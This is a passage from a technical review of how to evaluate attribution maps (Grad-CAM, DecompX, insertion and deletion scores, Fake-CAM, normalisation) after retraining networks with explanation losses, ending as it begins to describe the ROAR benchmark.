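| Raw score of B | $0$ | $-2x_1$ |
| Gradient of A's raw score | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Probability of A | 0.953 | 0.953 |
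| Probability of A without $x_1$ | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Probability of A without $x_2$ | 0.881 | 0.881 |

The first map gives $x_1$ twice as much importance as $x_2$. The second gives $x_1$ none, although removing $x_1$ still reduces the network's confidence three times as much as removing $x_2$. If an annotator had outlined $x_2$ as the right evidence, the share of the map's weight inside the outline would have risen from a third to 100%.

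This change is easy to make in a real network. The last layer usually computes $z_c=w_c\cdot h(x)+b_c$, where $h(x)$ is a list of features from the layers below, $w_c$ holds the weights for class $c$ and $b_c$ is a constant. Adding one vector $v$ to the weights of every class adds $v\cdot h(x)$ to every raw score. This doesn't change the task loss, so an explanation loss can push the weights in this direction without increasing the task loss.

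Grad-CAM has the same problem. At the final stage of a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM weights each feature map in proportion to the last layer's weight for that feature, so adding $v$ changes the heat map. Akter and colleagues computed Grad-CAM at this stage, from raw scores, in their study of brain scans. Such a shift could therefore explain part of their gain in localisation. It can't have been the only change, because accuracy also rose, from 93.63% to 94.87%.

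A map can change while the decision stays the same even when training uses no explanation loss. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two training runs can produce networks with the same outputs and probability gradients around a given input but very different raw-score gradients. A difference between the maps of $f_0$ and $f_1$ is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the networks decide differently.

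### Which checks detect the change

The deletion score detects the change in the map if it uses probabilities. With the original map, we remove $x_1$ first, so A's probability falls to 0.731 and then to 0.500, an average of 0.616. With the altered map, we remove $x_2$ first, which gives 0.881 and then 0.500, an average of 0.690. A lower score is better, so the altered map correctly scores worse.

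A deletion test on raw scores gives the opposite result. In the altered network, removing $x_2$ lowers A's raw score from 1 to 0, while removing $x_1$ leaves it at 1, so the altered map looks perfect. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend measuring deletion by the change in probability or accuracy, not by the change in raw scores alone.

A second attribution method doesn't help if it explains the same raw score. When applied to the altered network's score for A with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients, SHAP and occlusion all give attributions of (0, 1), which match the altered gradient.

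What does help is to explain the difference between two raw scores. Whatever the shift adds to A it also adds to B, so it drops out, and the gradient of $z_A-z_B$ is (2, 1) in both versions. With more than two classes, the gradient of the probability does the same job:

$$\nabla p_t=p_t(1-p_t)\Big(\nabla z_t-\sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s\nabla z_s\Big),\qquad \alpha_s=\frac{p_s}{1-p_t} .$$

The weights $\alpha_s$ add up to 1, so $\nabla g$ cancels here too. The bracket compares the target class $t$ with its rivals and gives most weight to the strongest rivals.

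Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, tested the effect of this choice by repeating experiments from a 2022 paper by Wang and Wang. Using nine networks trained on ImageNet, they made tiny changes to the pixels in the direction of each gradient. Changes along the raw-score gradient raised the target class's raw score, while changes along the weighted difference raised its probability and the networks' accuracy.

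They also used photographs of birds on which a classifier was uncertain between two species. On average, the runner-up had 28.8% of their combined probability. When they kept the areas that Grad-CAM marked as favouring the runner-up and blurred the rest, this share rose to 46.1% with maps of the raw score and to 75.9% with maps of the weighted difference. Subtracting the plain average score of all the other classes also cancels the shift, but in these experiments it gave results similar to those from the raw score, because hundreds of irrelevant classes diluted the one relevant class.

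Probability gradients also have weaknesses. When the network is almost certain, $p_t(1-p_t)$ is close to zero, and noise can overwhelm the small gradient that results. Srinivas and Fleuret show that two networks whose losses are nearly equal everywhere can still have very different loss gradients, because small, rapid fluctuations can change the gradient a lot while barely changing the loss. Comparing outputs after deletion is safer because it doesn't depend on gradients.

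Even the correct deletion test can mislead about what retraining achieved. In the reverse of the example, retraining starts from the network with the poor map and improves its deletion score from 0.690 to 0.616. The map has become more faithful, but the network doesn't depend more on $x_1$, because it gives the same answers as before. One way to check whether only the map has changed is to remove parts of the input in the same order for both networks. If the probabilities match at every step, whichever order is tried, only the map has changed.

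Another way is to test the new maps on the old network. Srinivas and Fleuret did this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained a network to keep its input gradients small, used its maps to choose the least relevant pixels, removed those pixels and measured the accuracy of an ordinary network. Those maps identified unimportant pixels better than the ordinary network's own maps did. Since the tested network was the same in both cases, neither robustness to masking nor a change in which pixels the network relies on can explain the difference. A training penalty can thus produce better maps for a network trained without it.

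### The test with held-out methods

A loss computed from one attribution method can also fall for reasons unrelated to softmax. The obvious precaution is to check the retrained network with attribution methods not used in training. If the network really relies more on the target words or regions, those methods should also give them higher attributions.

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, carried out this test on a Transformer that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. People had marked the words in each training sentence that justify its label. To set the target weights, the researchers spread a total of 1 evenly over those words, so four marked words got 0.25 each. They then penalised the network for the average distance between these targets and its attention weights in the top layer. They trained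 15 networks from different random seeds for each setting.

To measure agreement with the human targets, they used a score from 0 to 100 that gives the chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one. A random ranking scores 50. On sentences held back from training, the averages were:

| Attribution method | Ordinary training | Guided by top-layer attention |
|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention (guided) | 35.6 | 78.6 |
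| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| Input × gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 |
| DecompX without the classification head | 57.5 | 57.8 |
| DecompX with the classification head | 58.5 | 58.4 |

Attention ranked the marked words worse than chance before retraining and ranked them well afterward. The scores of four of the five held-out methods barely changed. ALTI's score rose by 5.5 points, perhaps because ALTI builds on attention and so reflects part of the change in the top layer. When Ferreira and colleagues compared rankings sentence by sentence, they again found that the held-out maps differed little more between guided and ordinary networks than between two ordinary networks with different seeds.

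Without the held-out methods, the experiment would have looked like a success. The guided networks also did slightly better on other kinds of review. On full-length film reviews, their average F1, a measure of accuracy that treats the two classes equally, was 93.10, against 91.01 for ordinary training. The held-out maps give no sign that the networks used the marked words more, which would have been a natural explanation for the gain. Much of it came from fewer bad runs among the 15.

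The same caution applies to other work that trains attention on human targets. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), the overlap between attention and the marked words rose from 0.019 to 0.572 as the weight of the explanation loss increased from 0 to 100. The relative gain is larger than the one Ferreira and colleagues found, but it was also measured on the explanation method that training guided.

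### Why methods that trace the whole network are harder to satisfy

Top-layer attention shows which word positions the network draws on in its last step, after the lower layers have mixed information between positions. Suppose a review contains the words "dull sequel" and the annotator has marked "dull", but the network relies on "sequel". The top-layer attention map gives 0.9 to the position of "dull" and 0.1 to the position of "sequel". If a lower layer has already filled the "dull" position with 80% information from "sequel", however, only $0.9\times0.2=0.18$ of what reaches the output comes from "dull".

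Retraining can satisfy a loss on top-layer attention by changing where that layer attends, while leaving the lower layers unchanged. Ferreira and colleagues measured agreement layer by layer and found that only the top layer had changed.

Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of all the layers, as the calculation above does for two, so a loss on rollout also directly affects the attention weights in every lower layer. Input × gradient multiplies each input value by its gradient, which is also computed through the whole network.

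DecompX is the most thorough of the held-out methods. Its developers, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, write the network's representation of each word as a sum of vectors, one for each word of the input, and carry these vectors through the layers separately. Attention is a weighted sum, so they can apply it to each vector in turn. Where a layer bends its input through a curve, they replace the curve with a straight line from zero to the value that the network actually reached. If the curve turns a total of 2 into 0.8, every piece shrinks by the factor 0.4, so pieces of 1.5 and 0.5 become 0.6 and 0.2 and still add up to 0.8. The classification head, which computes the class scores, finally turns each word's vector into a number. These numbers add up to the raw score of the class:

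$$z_c=\sum_k z_{c\leftarrow k} .$$

A held-out method is useful only if it tracks the network well, since a poor one might produce the same map even when the network's reliance on its inputs had changed. There is good evidence that DecompX tracks networks well. When Modarressi and colleagues masked the words it ranked highest in film-review sentences, accuracy fell to 40.80%, averaged over different amounts of masking, compared with 57.65% for ALTI's ranking and 64.48% for integrated gradients. Ferreira and colleagues ran a similar check on their own classifier before retraining, and DecompX and ALTI again performed best.

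### What real changes cost

When the usual training guided rollout or input × gradient maps, even those maps hardly improved. Rollout went from 27.9 to 28.7 and input × gradient from 50.7 to 53.8. Ferreira and colleagues had chosen the training settings by classification loss. The explanation loss on rollout stayed at 0.064, twice the 0.032 that a network reached when trained on that loss alone.

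They then turned the explanation loss into a requirement. The network had to minimise its classification loss while keeping the explanation loss close to the lowest attainable value. F1 in the table is for sentences like those in training, full-length film reviews and Amazon reviews:

| Training | Agreement, guided method | Agreement, DecompX with head | F1, similar sentences | F1, full film reviews | F1, Amazon |
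|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 58.5 | 94.36 | 91.01 | 83.89 |
| Required: top-layer attention | 87.6 | 57.6 | 94.45 | 90.59 | 83.38 |
| Required: rollout | 89.1 | 76.9 | 91.11 | 89.56 | 81.44 |
| Required: input × gradient | 81.5 | 61.3 | 91.59 | 75.80 | 79.95 |

Attention met the requirement with almost no loss in F1, but DecompX still showed no improvement. With rollout, agreement rose under every held-out method, but F1 fell by about 3 points on similar sentences and by 1.5 to 2.5 points on the other datasets. With input × gradient, agreement rose slightly under DecompX, but F1 on full-length reviews fell by 15 points on average, with a spread of about the same size between seeds.

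DecompX with the head divides up a raw score, so a shift in the raw scores could have produced its higher results. DecompX without the head stops before the class scores, so a shift made in the last layer cannot affect it, yet its result also rose, from 57.5 to 81.3 with rollout. Together with the drop in F1, this makes it likely that the network's use of words really changed.

These results also weaken the usual argument for training on human targets. The networks that came to rely more on the marked words did worse on new kinds of review, and those that did better showed no such increase. Ferreira and colleagues tested one pre-trained model on one task, so the size of the trade-off may well differ with other models or tasks.

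### What agreement between methods can hide

The test needs some adjustment when the targets come from the network itself, because there is no human annotation to compare with. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, for example, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on tables of data, such as house prices, with a loss that rewards agreement between the input gradient and integrated gradients.

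Explanation methods that were not used in the loss also agreed more. On the housing data, SmoothGrad and LIME ranked 56% of feature pairs in the same order before training with the new loss and 79% after. On a dataset about electricity prices, training with the new loss reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points.

To check whether the methods now agreed on uninformative maps, Schwarzschild and colleagues added columns of random numbers to the data. For the electricity network, LIME put at least one random column among its top five features 11.8% of the time before the change and 9.1% after it. A random ranking would have done so more than 98% of the time, so the maps were still informative.

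Much of the agreement between methods is better explained by the retrained networks having become closer to linear than by their relying on new evidence. A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so the gradient at one point, its average along a path and its average over noisy copies of the input are all equal. Linearity can't be the full explanation, because a standard penalty on large weights also made the networks more linear without making the methods agree. Still, a network can become easier to describe without depending more on the features its map had marked. Held-out agreement is therefore much stronger evidence that the maps became more faithful than that the networks changed which features they rely on.

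Methods can also agree because they share a blind spot, such as explaining the same raw score. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found another in methods that send relevance backwards through the network by special rules instead of the ordinary gradient. The maps from seven of the eight methods they tested depended little on the later layers. Many of these rules multiply the relevance at each layer by a matrix with no negative entries, so after many layers it points in almost the same direction whatever its starting values. For one picture, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly identical. If retraining changed only the later layers, a guided method and a held-out method from this family could both fail to show the change.

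*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares different methods' attributions for a network's internal features, both with one another and with the measured effects of changing those features. In one of two settings, integrated gradients, SHAP and a third method correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 but matched the measured effects poorly. *Order in the Court* (2021) had already argued that correlation between rankings can't measure their quality unless the true ranking is known, and *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) questions whether a single ideal ranking exists.

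A good held-out method should therefore work differently from the guided one but explain the same thing. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement between methods is informative only when they explain the same output, use the same baseline and change the input in the same way. Ferreira and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by comparing each method's explanations before and after retraining.

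### When methods disagree

The guided map may be right even if it improves and the held-out maps do not. Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, report what is probably such a case. They used images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square identifies the digit. In the test images, the shade is random, so a network that relies on the square makes errors.

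With ordinary training, test accuracy was 78.9%. Friedrich and colleagues then used human-provided masks to penalise input gradients on the square. They measured how much of the square each method's map still marked:

| Attribution method | Ordinary training | Input gradients penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient (guided) | 23.1% | 0.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 41.3% | 0.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 38.7% | 13.3% |
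| LIME | 59.8% | 32.1% |

Test accuracy rose to 98.8%, the same as for a network trained on digits without squares. The held-out Grad-CAM and LIME maps, which suggest that the network still uses the square, therefore appear to exaggerate what is left of the shortcut, although accuracy can't rule out a weak dependence that never changes an answer. Integrated gradients fell to zero along with the guided method, as one would expect, since the two are closely related.

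Adding the disagreeing method to the loss doesn't show which map was right. When Friedrich and colleagues penalised input gradients and Grad-CAM together, Grad-CAM's figure fell to 3.1%, but Grad-CAM was no longer a held-out method. LIME, which was still held out, stayed at 29.6%, and accuracy was 98.1%.

The decision can also change while the maps still mark the same feature. Friedrich and colleagues tested another method, HINT, which rewards Grad-CAM attributions on the digit instead of penalising those on the square. With HINT, the share of the square that Grad-CAM marked rose from 38.7% to 46.8%, and LIME still marked 53.8% of it. But accuracy on the test images, where the square doesn't help identify the digit, rose from 78.9% to 96.6%.

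## Insertion and deletion scores before and after retraining

Petsiuk and colleagues designed insertion and deletion scores to compare several maps of one network. Since the network is the same for every map, a difference between two scores can only come from how the maps rank the evidence. This isn't true of a comparison before and after retraining, because retraining changes both the network and the ranking. The new network alone can greatly change both the insertion and deletion scores, even if its maps rank the evidence no better than before.

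### What moves the scores besides the ranking

Both scores average the network's confidence on partly blanked images. With a random ranking, they average over the same kind of image, because restoring a random 30% of a picture leaves as much visible as deleting a random 70%. Random-order insertion and deletion scores are therefore almost equal if both use the same fill and many small steps. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested ten versions of a vision transformer and never found a difference of more than 0.001 between the two scores. They differed in the meadow picture because it has only four steps, so the full picture makes up a quarter of the insertion average and the blank one a quarter of the deletion average.

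Call the shared value $m$. A map that ranks better than chance then scores

$$\text{Ins}=m+g_{\text{ins}},\qquad \text{Del}=m-g_{\text{del}},$$

where $g_{\text{ins}}$ and $g_{\text{del}}$ are its gains over a random order. Masking robustness keeps confidence high on blanked images whichever parts are missing, so it raises $m$. If the gains stay the same, insertion improves and deletion worsens by the same amount, for any ranking.

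Calibration, the match between a network's confidence and how often it is right, has a different effect. Suppose the meadow network has only two classes, "cow" and "no cow", and retraining doubles all its raw scores. No answer changes, and neither does the order in which the regions matter. But the network becomes more confident in every answer, and the scores for the best ranking change as follows:

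| | Before | Raw scores doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the full picture | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Insertion | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Deletion | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Random-order insertion | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Insertion gain over random | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Insertion divided by confidence on the full picture | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Overconfidence can improve both scores and the gain over random, so it could account for part of the improvement that Jiao and colleagues found in them. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) consider step-by-step deletion unsuitable for comparing networks because calibration alone can change the result.

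Fine-tuning can change confidence in this way in real networks. Zhang fine-tuned a trained vision transformer on its ordinary labels, with no attribution loss. Accuracy fell from 83.7% to 81.6%, while average confidence increased from 0.78 to 0.89. The insertion score rose from 0.599 to 0.708.

The scores also depend on how many parts the network relies on. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, demonstrate this with two linear models:

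$$f_A=0.2x_1+0.3x_2+0.1x_3+0.4x_4,\qquad f_B=0.1x_2+0.7x_3+0.2x_4 .$$

Both models output 1 when all four inputs equal 1. The coefficients are the true attributions, so each model has a perfect map. Removing the inputs in the order of that map lowers $f_A$ by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. The average for $f_B$ is 0.90. This average, a form of comprehensiveness, equals the full-input output minus the deletion score. Model $f_B$ scores better only because it relies on fewer inputs.

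Subtracting a random-order baseline doesn't remove this difference. Removing inputs at random gives an average of 0.625 for both models, so the gain over random is 0.125 for $f_A$ and 0.275 for $f_B$. If retraining turned $f_A$ into $f_B$, the network would depend more on its top-ranked input, but its maps would be no more faithful. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading venues that compare such scores across models, including Bhalla and colleagues' work on distractor erasure.

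### Who benefits from masking robustness

ID-ExpO trains partly on masked images, so it should make a network more robust to masking than plain fine-tuning does. Yoshikawa and Iwata argue that this robustness puts ID-ExpO at a disadvantage. A network without such training may change its prediction sharply even when the inserted or removed pixels are unimportant, which could give it undeservedly good scores. ID-ExpO still scored best, so they conclude that its maps are more faithful.

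This argument holds for deletion, because a fragile network loses confidence whatever is removed, which lowers, and so improves, its deletion score under any ranking. But fragility usually worsens the insertion score, because the network remains unsure until most of the image is restored. Robustness to masking therefore makes it harder for ID-ExpO to do better on deletion and easier for it to do better on insertion.

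ID-ExpO improved both scores on most test images, so masking robustness can't fully explain the gains. A change in calibration could still explain part of them. Both scores stop at 30% or 50% of the pixels, so insertion is measured on mostly blank images and deletion on mostly intact ones. Random pixel orders therefore no longer give equal insertion and deletion scores, and each score needs its own baseline.

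They also compared their network, a ResNet-18, with a larger, adversarially trained ResNet-50. With Grad-CAM, the ResNet-50 scored 0.282 on insertion and 0.433 on deletion. They concluded that ID-ExpO improves faithfulness more than adversarial training does. But the two networks differ in size, training and probably confidence, and a network that is less confident about every masked image would have a low insertion score even if its attribution maps were perfect.

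### Subtracting the score of a random order

The simplest remedy is to score a random order on each network, using the same images, fill and steps, and to report the gain over it. These invented figures show what that can reveal:

| Invented figures | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion with the network's own map | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Insertion with a random order | 0.40 | 0.62 |
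| Gain over random | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Confidence on the full image | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Insertion divided by that confidence | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The map's advantage over a random order shrinks from 0.20 to 0.13. Its raw score rises by 0.15, which would normally count as a success, but the random order's score rises by 0.22. Dividing by the confidence on the full image doesn't reveal the smaller advantage, because robustness to masking mainly affects the partly blanked images.

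The smaller gain doesn't prove that the map got worse, either. If the confidence on the full image is roughly the highest score any ranking could reach, the largest possible gain was 0.40 before retraining, of which the map achieved half, and 0.28 afterwards, of which it achieved 46%. These scores give no evidence of a better ranking.

Zhang's study shows how two sensible corrections can give conflicting results. Zhang examined whether vision transformers are easier to interpret after pruning, which sets most of a network's weights to zero. Some of the pruned networks recovered their accuracy through distillation, which trained them to imitate the original network's outputs. On 2,000 images, Zhang computed the gain over random from each image's raw scores. For the normalised score, Zhang divided each image's insertion score by the network's confidence on the unmasked image.

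| | Original | Fine-tuned, not pruned | 70% pruned, distilled | 90% pruned, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on unmasked images | 0.775 | 0.889 | 0.748 | 0.524 |
| Insertion | 0.599 | 0.708 | 0.557 | 0.321 |
| Random-order insertion | 0.394 | 0.384 | 0.301 | 0.082 |
| Insertion gain over random | 0.205 | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.239 |
| Normalised insertion | 0.770 | 0.790 | 0.738 | 0.599 |
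| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.216 | 0.210 | 0.184 | 0.076 |
| Deletion gain over random | 0.178 | 0.175 | 0.117 | 0.006 |

In the network with 70% of its weights removed, the maps appear to have improved when judged by insertion gain, but to have got worse when judged by normalised insertion. The gain rose because the random-order score fell by 0.093, more than twice as much as the score with the map did. Pruning had made the network fragile. When Zhang replaced a random tenth of each network's internal activations with their average values in another test, the original network kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70% pruned one kept 55%, and the 90% pruned one kept 1%.

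Fragility also explains the low deletion scores. The most heavily pruned network scores 0.076, barely better than the 0.082 that a random order achieves. When $m$ is this low, removing the right pixels can hardly lower confidence further, so the deletion gain has little room. In a very robust network, a high $m$ leaves little room for the insertion gain instead. Both gains therefore belong in any report. Their sum, which equals insertion minus deletion, changed much less than either gain, from 0.383 for the original network to 0.373 for the 70% pruned one.

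The fine-tuned network's insertion gain rose from 0.205 to 0.324 without any pruning or attribution loss. Even a gain over random must therefore be compared with the gain of a network that had the same amount of ordinary training.

Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) also used a random order to compare standard and noise-resistant networks in *EvalAttAI*, but they rescaled each accuracy curve so that the random order always equals one. Such ratios exaggerate the results of fragile networks. In Zhang's figures, the insertion score was 1.5 times the random-order score for the original network and 3.9 times for the 90% pruned one, although the difference between the insertion and random-order scores had grown only slightly.

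### The brain-scan experiment

The evaluation by Akter and colleagues is informative even though it lacks a random-order baseline. They used 3,064 scans from 233 patients, each with a meningioma, glioma or pituitary tumour. They trained one ResNet-50 with the usual classification loss and another with an added consistency loss on its Grad-CAM maps. The consistency loss makes each scan's maps before and after a transformation more similar, and the maps of different scans less similar.

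They divided the patients into five groups, or folds, and tested on each in turn, keeping all scans from one patient in the same fold. Both networks trained for 20 epochs on the same patients, so extra epochs can't explain the differences. The figures below are averages over the folds, with the standard deviation between folds:

| | Classification loss only | With the consistency loss |
|---|---|---|
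| Accuracy | 93.63% ± 1.91 | 94.87% ± 1.56 |
| Highest-scoring pixel inside the tumour | 27.24% ± 3.76 | 36.02% ± 4.00 |
| Share of the map's weight inside the tumour | 11.17% ± 1.60 | 18.01% ± 2.70 |
| Insertion | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.07 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 0.41 ± 0.07 |
| Region removal (higher is better) | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.07 |

The region removal score comes from dividing each scan into 70 patches and removing them in the order of their average attribution.

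Insertion improved by 0.05 and deletion got worse by 0.05, so insertion minus deletion is 0.37 for both networks. If both tests used the same fill, the two gains over random order add up to the same total with and without the consistency loss. This would happen if both curves had moved up and the ranking were no better. It would also happen if the ranking had improved on insertion and worsened equally on deletion, and only random-order scores could distinguish the two explanations. The consistency loss never blanks any part of a scan, so any added robustness to masking would be a side effect.

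The results for individual tumour types are less uniform. For meningioma, insertion fell from 0.96 to 0.90, while deletion improved from 0.69 to 0.41 and region removal from 0.44 to 0.53. For glioma, insertion rose from 0.81 to 0.92, but region removal fell from 0.42 to 0.39. These figures also varied a lot between folds; the standard deviation for meningioma deletion with the consistency loss was 0.23.

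An average of 0.96 during insertion means the first network was already confident of "meningioma" when almost none of the scan was visible. It probably gives that answer to blank scans in general. This would also explain its pituitary scores, which were only 0.43 for insertion and 0.07 for deletion, because blanking a scan would move the prediction away from "pituitary" regardless of the ranking. The preference for "meningioma" seems weaker with the consistency loss, so part of the change in scores may reflect a new default answer for blank scans. Running both networks on a completely blank scan would quickly check this.

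Accuracy on the pituitary scans also depended little on localisation. The highest-scoring pixel lay inside the tumour in 7.13% of scans without the consistency loss and 12.67% with it, yet both networks classified more than 94% of these scans correctly. The random crops used in training kept as little as 8% of a scan's area, so some may have left out the tumour, which would encourage a network to rely on the tumour's surroundings.

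Akter and colleagues draw no statistical conclusions from the small differences. They argue only that localisation and faithfulness need separate measurement, and their results support this. The folds show how much the results vary between patients, but they used only one random seed, so the variation between training runs is unknown. They also never measured how consistent the maps were after transformations, the property their loss was meant to improve.

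### Fake-CAM

Some faithfulness measures give good scores to maps that contain no information. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with Fake-CAM, a map that gives every pixel a score of 1 except the top-left one, which gets 0. The paper tests Fake-CAM on two measures common in work on Grad-CAM and its variants. Both multiply the image by its map, so that high-scoring areas stay visible and low-scoring ones go dark. Average Drop is the percentage of confidence the network loses on the masked image (lower is better). Average Increase is the share of images on which confidence rises instead (higher is better).

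Multiplying an image by Fake-CAM changes one corner pixel, so the network sees almost the original picture. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the results were:

| Network and map | Average Drop | Average Increase | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 35.70 | 32.87 |
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 19.56 | 11.12 |
| VGG-16, Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 | 47.00 | 9.52 |
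| ResNet-50, Fake-CAM | 0.38 | 47.54 | 38.72 | 38.06 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 32.99 | 24.27 | 48.48 | 17.49 |
| ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 8.61 | 46.00 | 54.16 | 13.33 |

Score-CAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that uses measured confidence instead of gradients. On both networks, Fake-CAM beats the real methods on Average Drop and Average Increase. Dividing by the confidence on the full image doesn't prevent this, because Average Drop already does so. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) also notes that a map of all ones gets the best possible Average Drop. If a loss spreads a network's maps over more of the image, Average Drop will tend to improve even if the ranking doesn't, so a claimed improvement needs to be reported with the average area of the maps.

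Insertion and deletion reveal that Fake-CAM is uninformative because they use only the ranking of pixels, and all but one of Fake-CAM's pixels tie. Its insertion and deletion scores are close to each other, as expected from an order without information. Fake-CAM can therefore serve as a rough substitute for a random-order baseline, although its order depends on how the software breaks ties. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM had a worse insertion score than Fake-CAM but a much better deletion score. A reader who saw only Grad-CAM's 19.56 would not know that Fake-CAM had reached 35.70.

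Poppi and colleagues proposed combining Average Drop with measures of how stable the map remains when the network is given the image multiplied by the map, and of how little the map marks overall. Fake-CAM scores 0.01 out of 100 on the combination. But a measure that penalises large maps also penalises a faithful map of a network that uses most of the image, and it rewards retraining for making maps smaller.

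### Correcting for the attainable range and the fill

Edin and colleagues propose comparing each score with the best and worst that any ranking could achieve on the same network and input:

$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{lowest attainable}}{\text{highest attainable}-\text{lowest attainable}} .$$

For the two linear models above, the average drop can range from 0.50 to 0.75 for $f_A$ and from 0.35 to 0.90 for $f_B$. A perfect map gets a normalised score of 1 on both, however many inputs each model uses.

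The ranges also differ widely between real networks. On the same short reviews, the highest attainable score averaged about 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be very good for the first and poor for the second. Normalising the scores changed the ranking of the models more than the ranking of the attribution methods. For comprehensiveness on a set of news texts, the rank correlation between the rankings before and after normalisation was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. Edin and colleagues argue that scores need to be normalised even when the networks differ only in their random seed.

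Finding the limits exactly requires trying every possible order, which is feasible only for very short texts. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues used a search that keeps only the most promising orders at each step. It took about a minute for a hundred-word text on a powerful graphics processor. Images have far more parts and need a different approach. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) train a separate network to produce maps with the best possible insertion and deletion scores for a fixed classifier. Training one such network for the classifier before retraining and another for it afterwards could give a rough estimate of the best scores possible for each version.

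Hesse and colleagues divide an image into 16 patches and delete one at a time, instead of computing a whole curve. They record how much each deletion lowers the raw score of the correct class, then compute the rank correlation between these drops and the patches' attributions. Doubling the network's raw scores does not change the result. Adding the same function to every class's raw score can still change it, as in the two-class example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, but using the difference between two raw scores would prevent that. Deleting single patches also misses redundant evidence. If either of two patches is enough for the prediction, deleting just one has no effect.

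None of these corrections removes the effect of the fill. Schinagl and colleagues list the usual choices as a black image, an average colour and a blurred copy of the picture. A network trained on masked images has learned to handle the fill used in training, so its scores may improve only with that fill. For example, Jiao and colleagues' search starts from a black image in both training and evaluation. Repeating the evaluation with a blurred copy and an average colour would show whether the improvement depends on black areas.

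Hesse and colleagues found that the ranking of attribution methods barely depended on what filled the missing patches. The ranking with black patches had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the ranking for random colours and 0.96 with the one for blurring. But they had first fine-tuned the network on images with missing patches for each fill, so the result may not apply to networks without that fine-tuning.

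Nielsen and colleagues used networks without such preparation and found that insertion and deletion ranked the methods in nearly opposite orders. For an ordinary ResNet-18, integrated gradients ranked first of six methods on deletion and last on insertion, while the reverse was true of Grad-CAM. They suspect that networks react to the abrupt edges of replaced pixels. If so, retraining that only makes maps smoother could improve insertion scores.

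### Testing old and new maps on both networks

The researcher can also compare maps while keeping the network fixed, by scoring the old and new maps on the old network and then on the new one. Srinivas and Fleuret tested one network's maps on another, which is half of this crossed design. The full version below follows from the reasoning above and is not an established protocol.

Confidence, calibration and masking robustness are properties of the network, so they are the same for both maps in each comparison. In all three invented cases below, an ordinary before-and-after report would show the same rise in insertion, from 0.60 to 0.75:

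| Invented insertion scores | Old network, old map | Old network, new map | New network, old map | New network, new map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the network's response to masking changed | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The map improved but reliance stayed the same | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Reliance changed and the map followed | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

If the retrained network's map is no better than the original network's map on either network, the whole rise in score comes from the change in the network. If the new map is better on both networks, including the original one, this suggests that retraining improved the map without changing what the network relies on. If each network scores best with its own map, the results support the stronger claim that the retrained network depends on different evidence and that its maps reflect the change. Only this third pattern supports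 that claim.

The deletion score should show the same pattern. A more overconfident network can exaggerate the difference between two maps' scores, so the ranking of the maps is more reliable than the size of the difference. It also helps to use only images that both networks assign to the same class, and to compute both maps for that class.

The crossed design has two weaknesses. A network that trained on images masked with its own maps may have learned to recognise those masks, which would improve the new map's scores on the new network. Repeating the test with a different fill and a held-out attribution method makes this bias less likely. Two ordinary networks trained from different random seeds may also each score somewhat better with their own maps, because they rely on slightly different evidence. Running the crossed design on such a pair first measures this advantage without attribution-guided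 retraining.

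## Scores from models adapted to missing features

The crossed design compares maps on a fixed network, but both networks still have to classify pictures with parts blanked out. Missingness bias can therefore distort the scores, since confidence may fall because a picture looks strange, even if the missing part was unimportant. Several tests address this by adapting a network to masked pictures before measuring anything.

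Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on unmasked photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs masked the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining tenth held enough information to classify most of the photographs.

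### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues built their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), on this observation. It has four steps:

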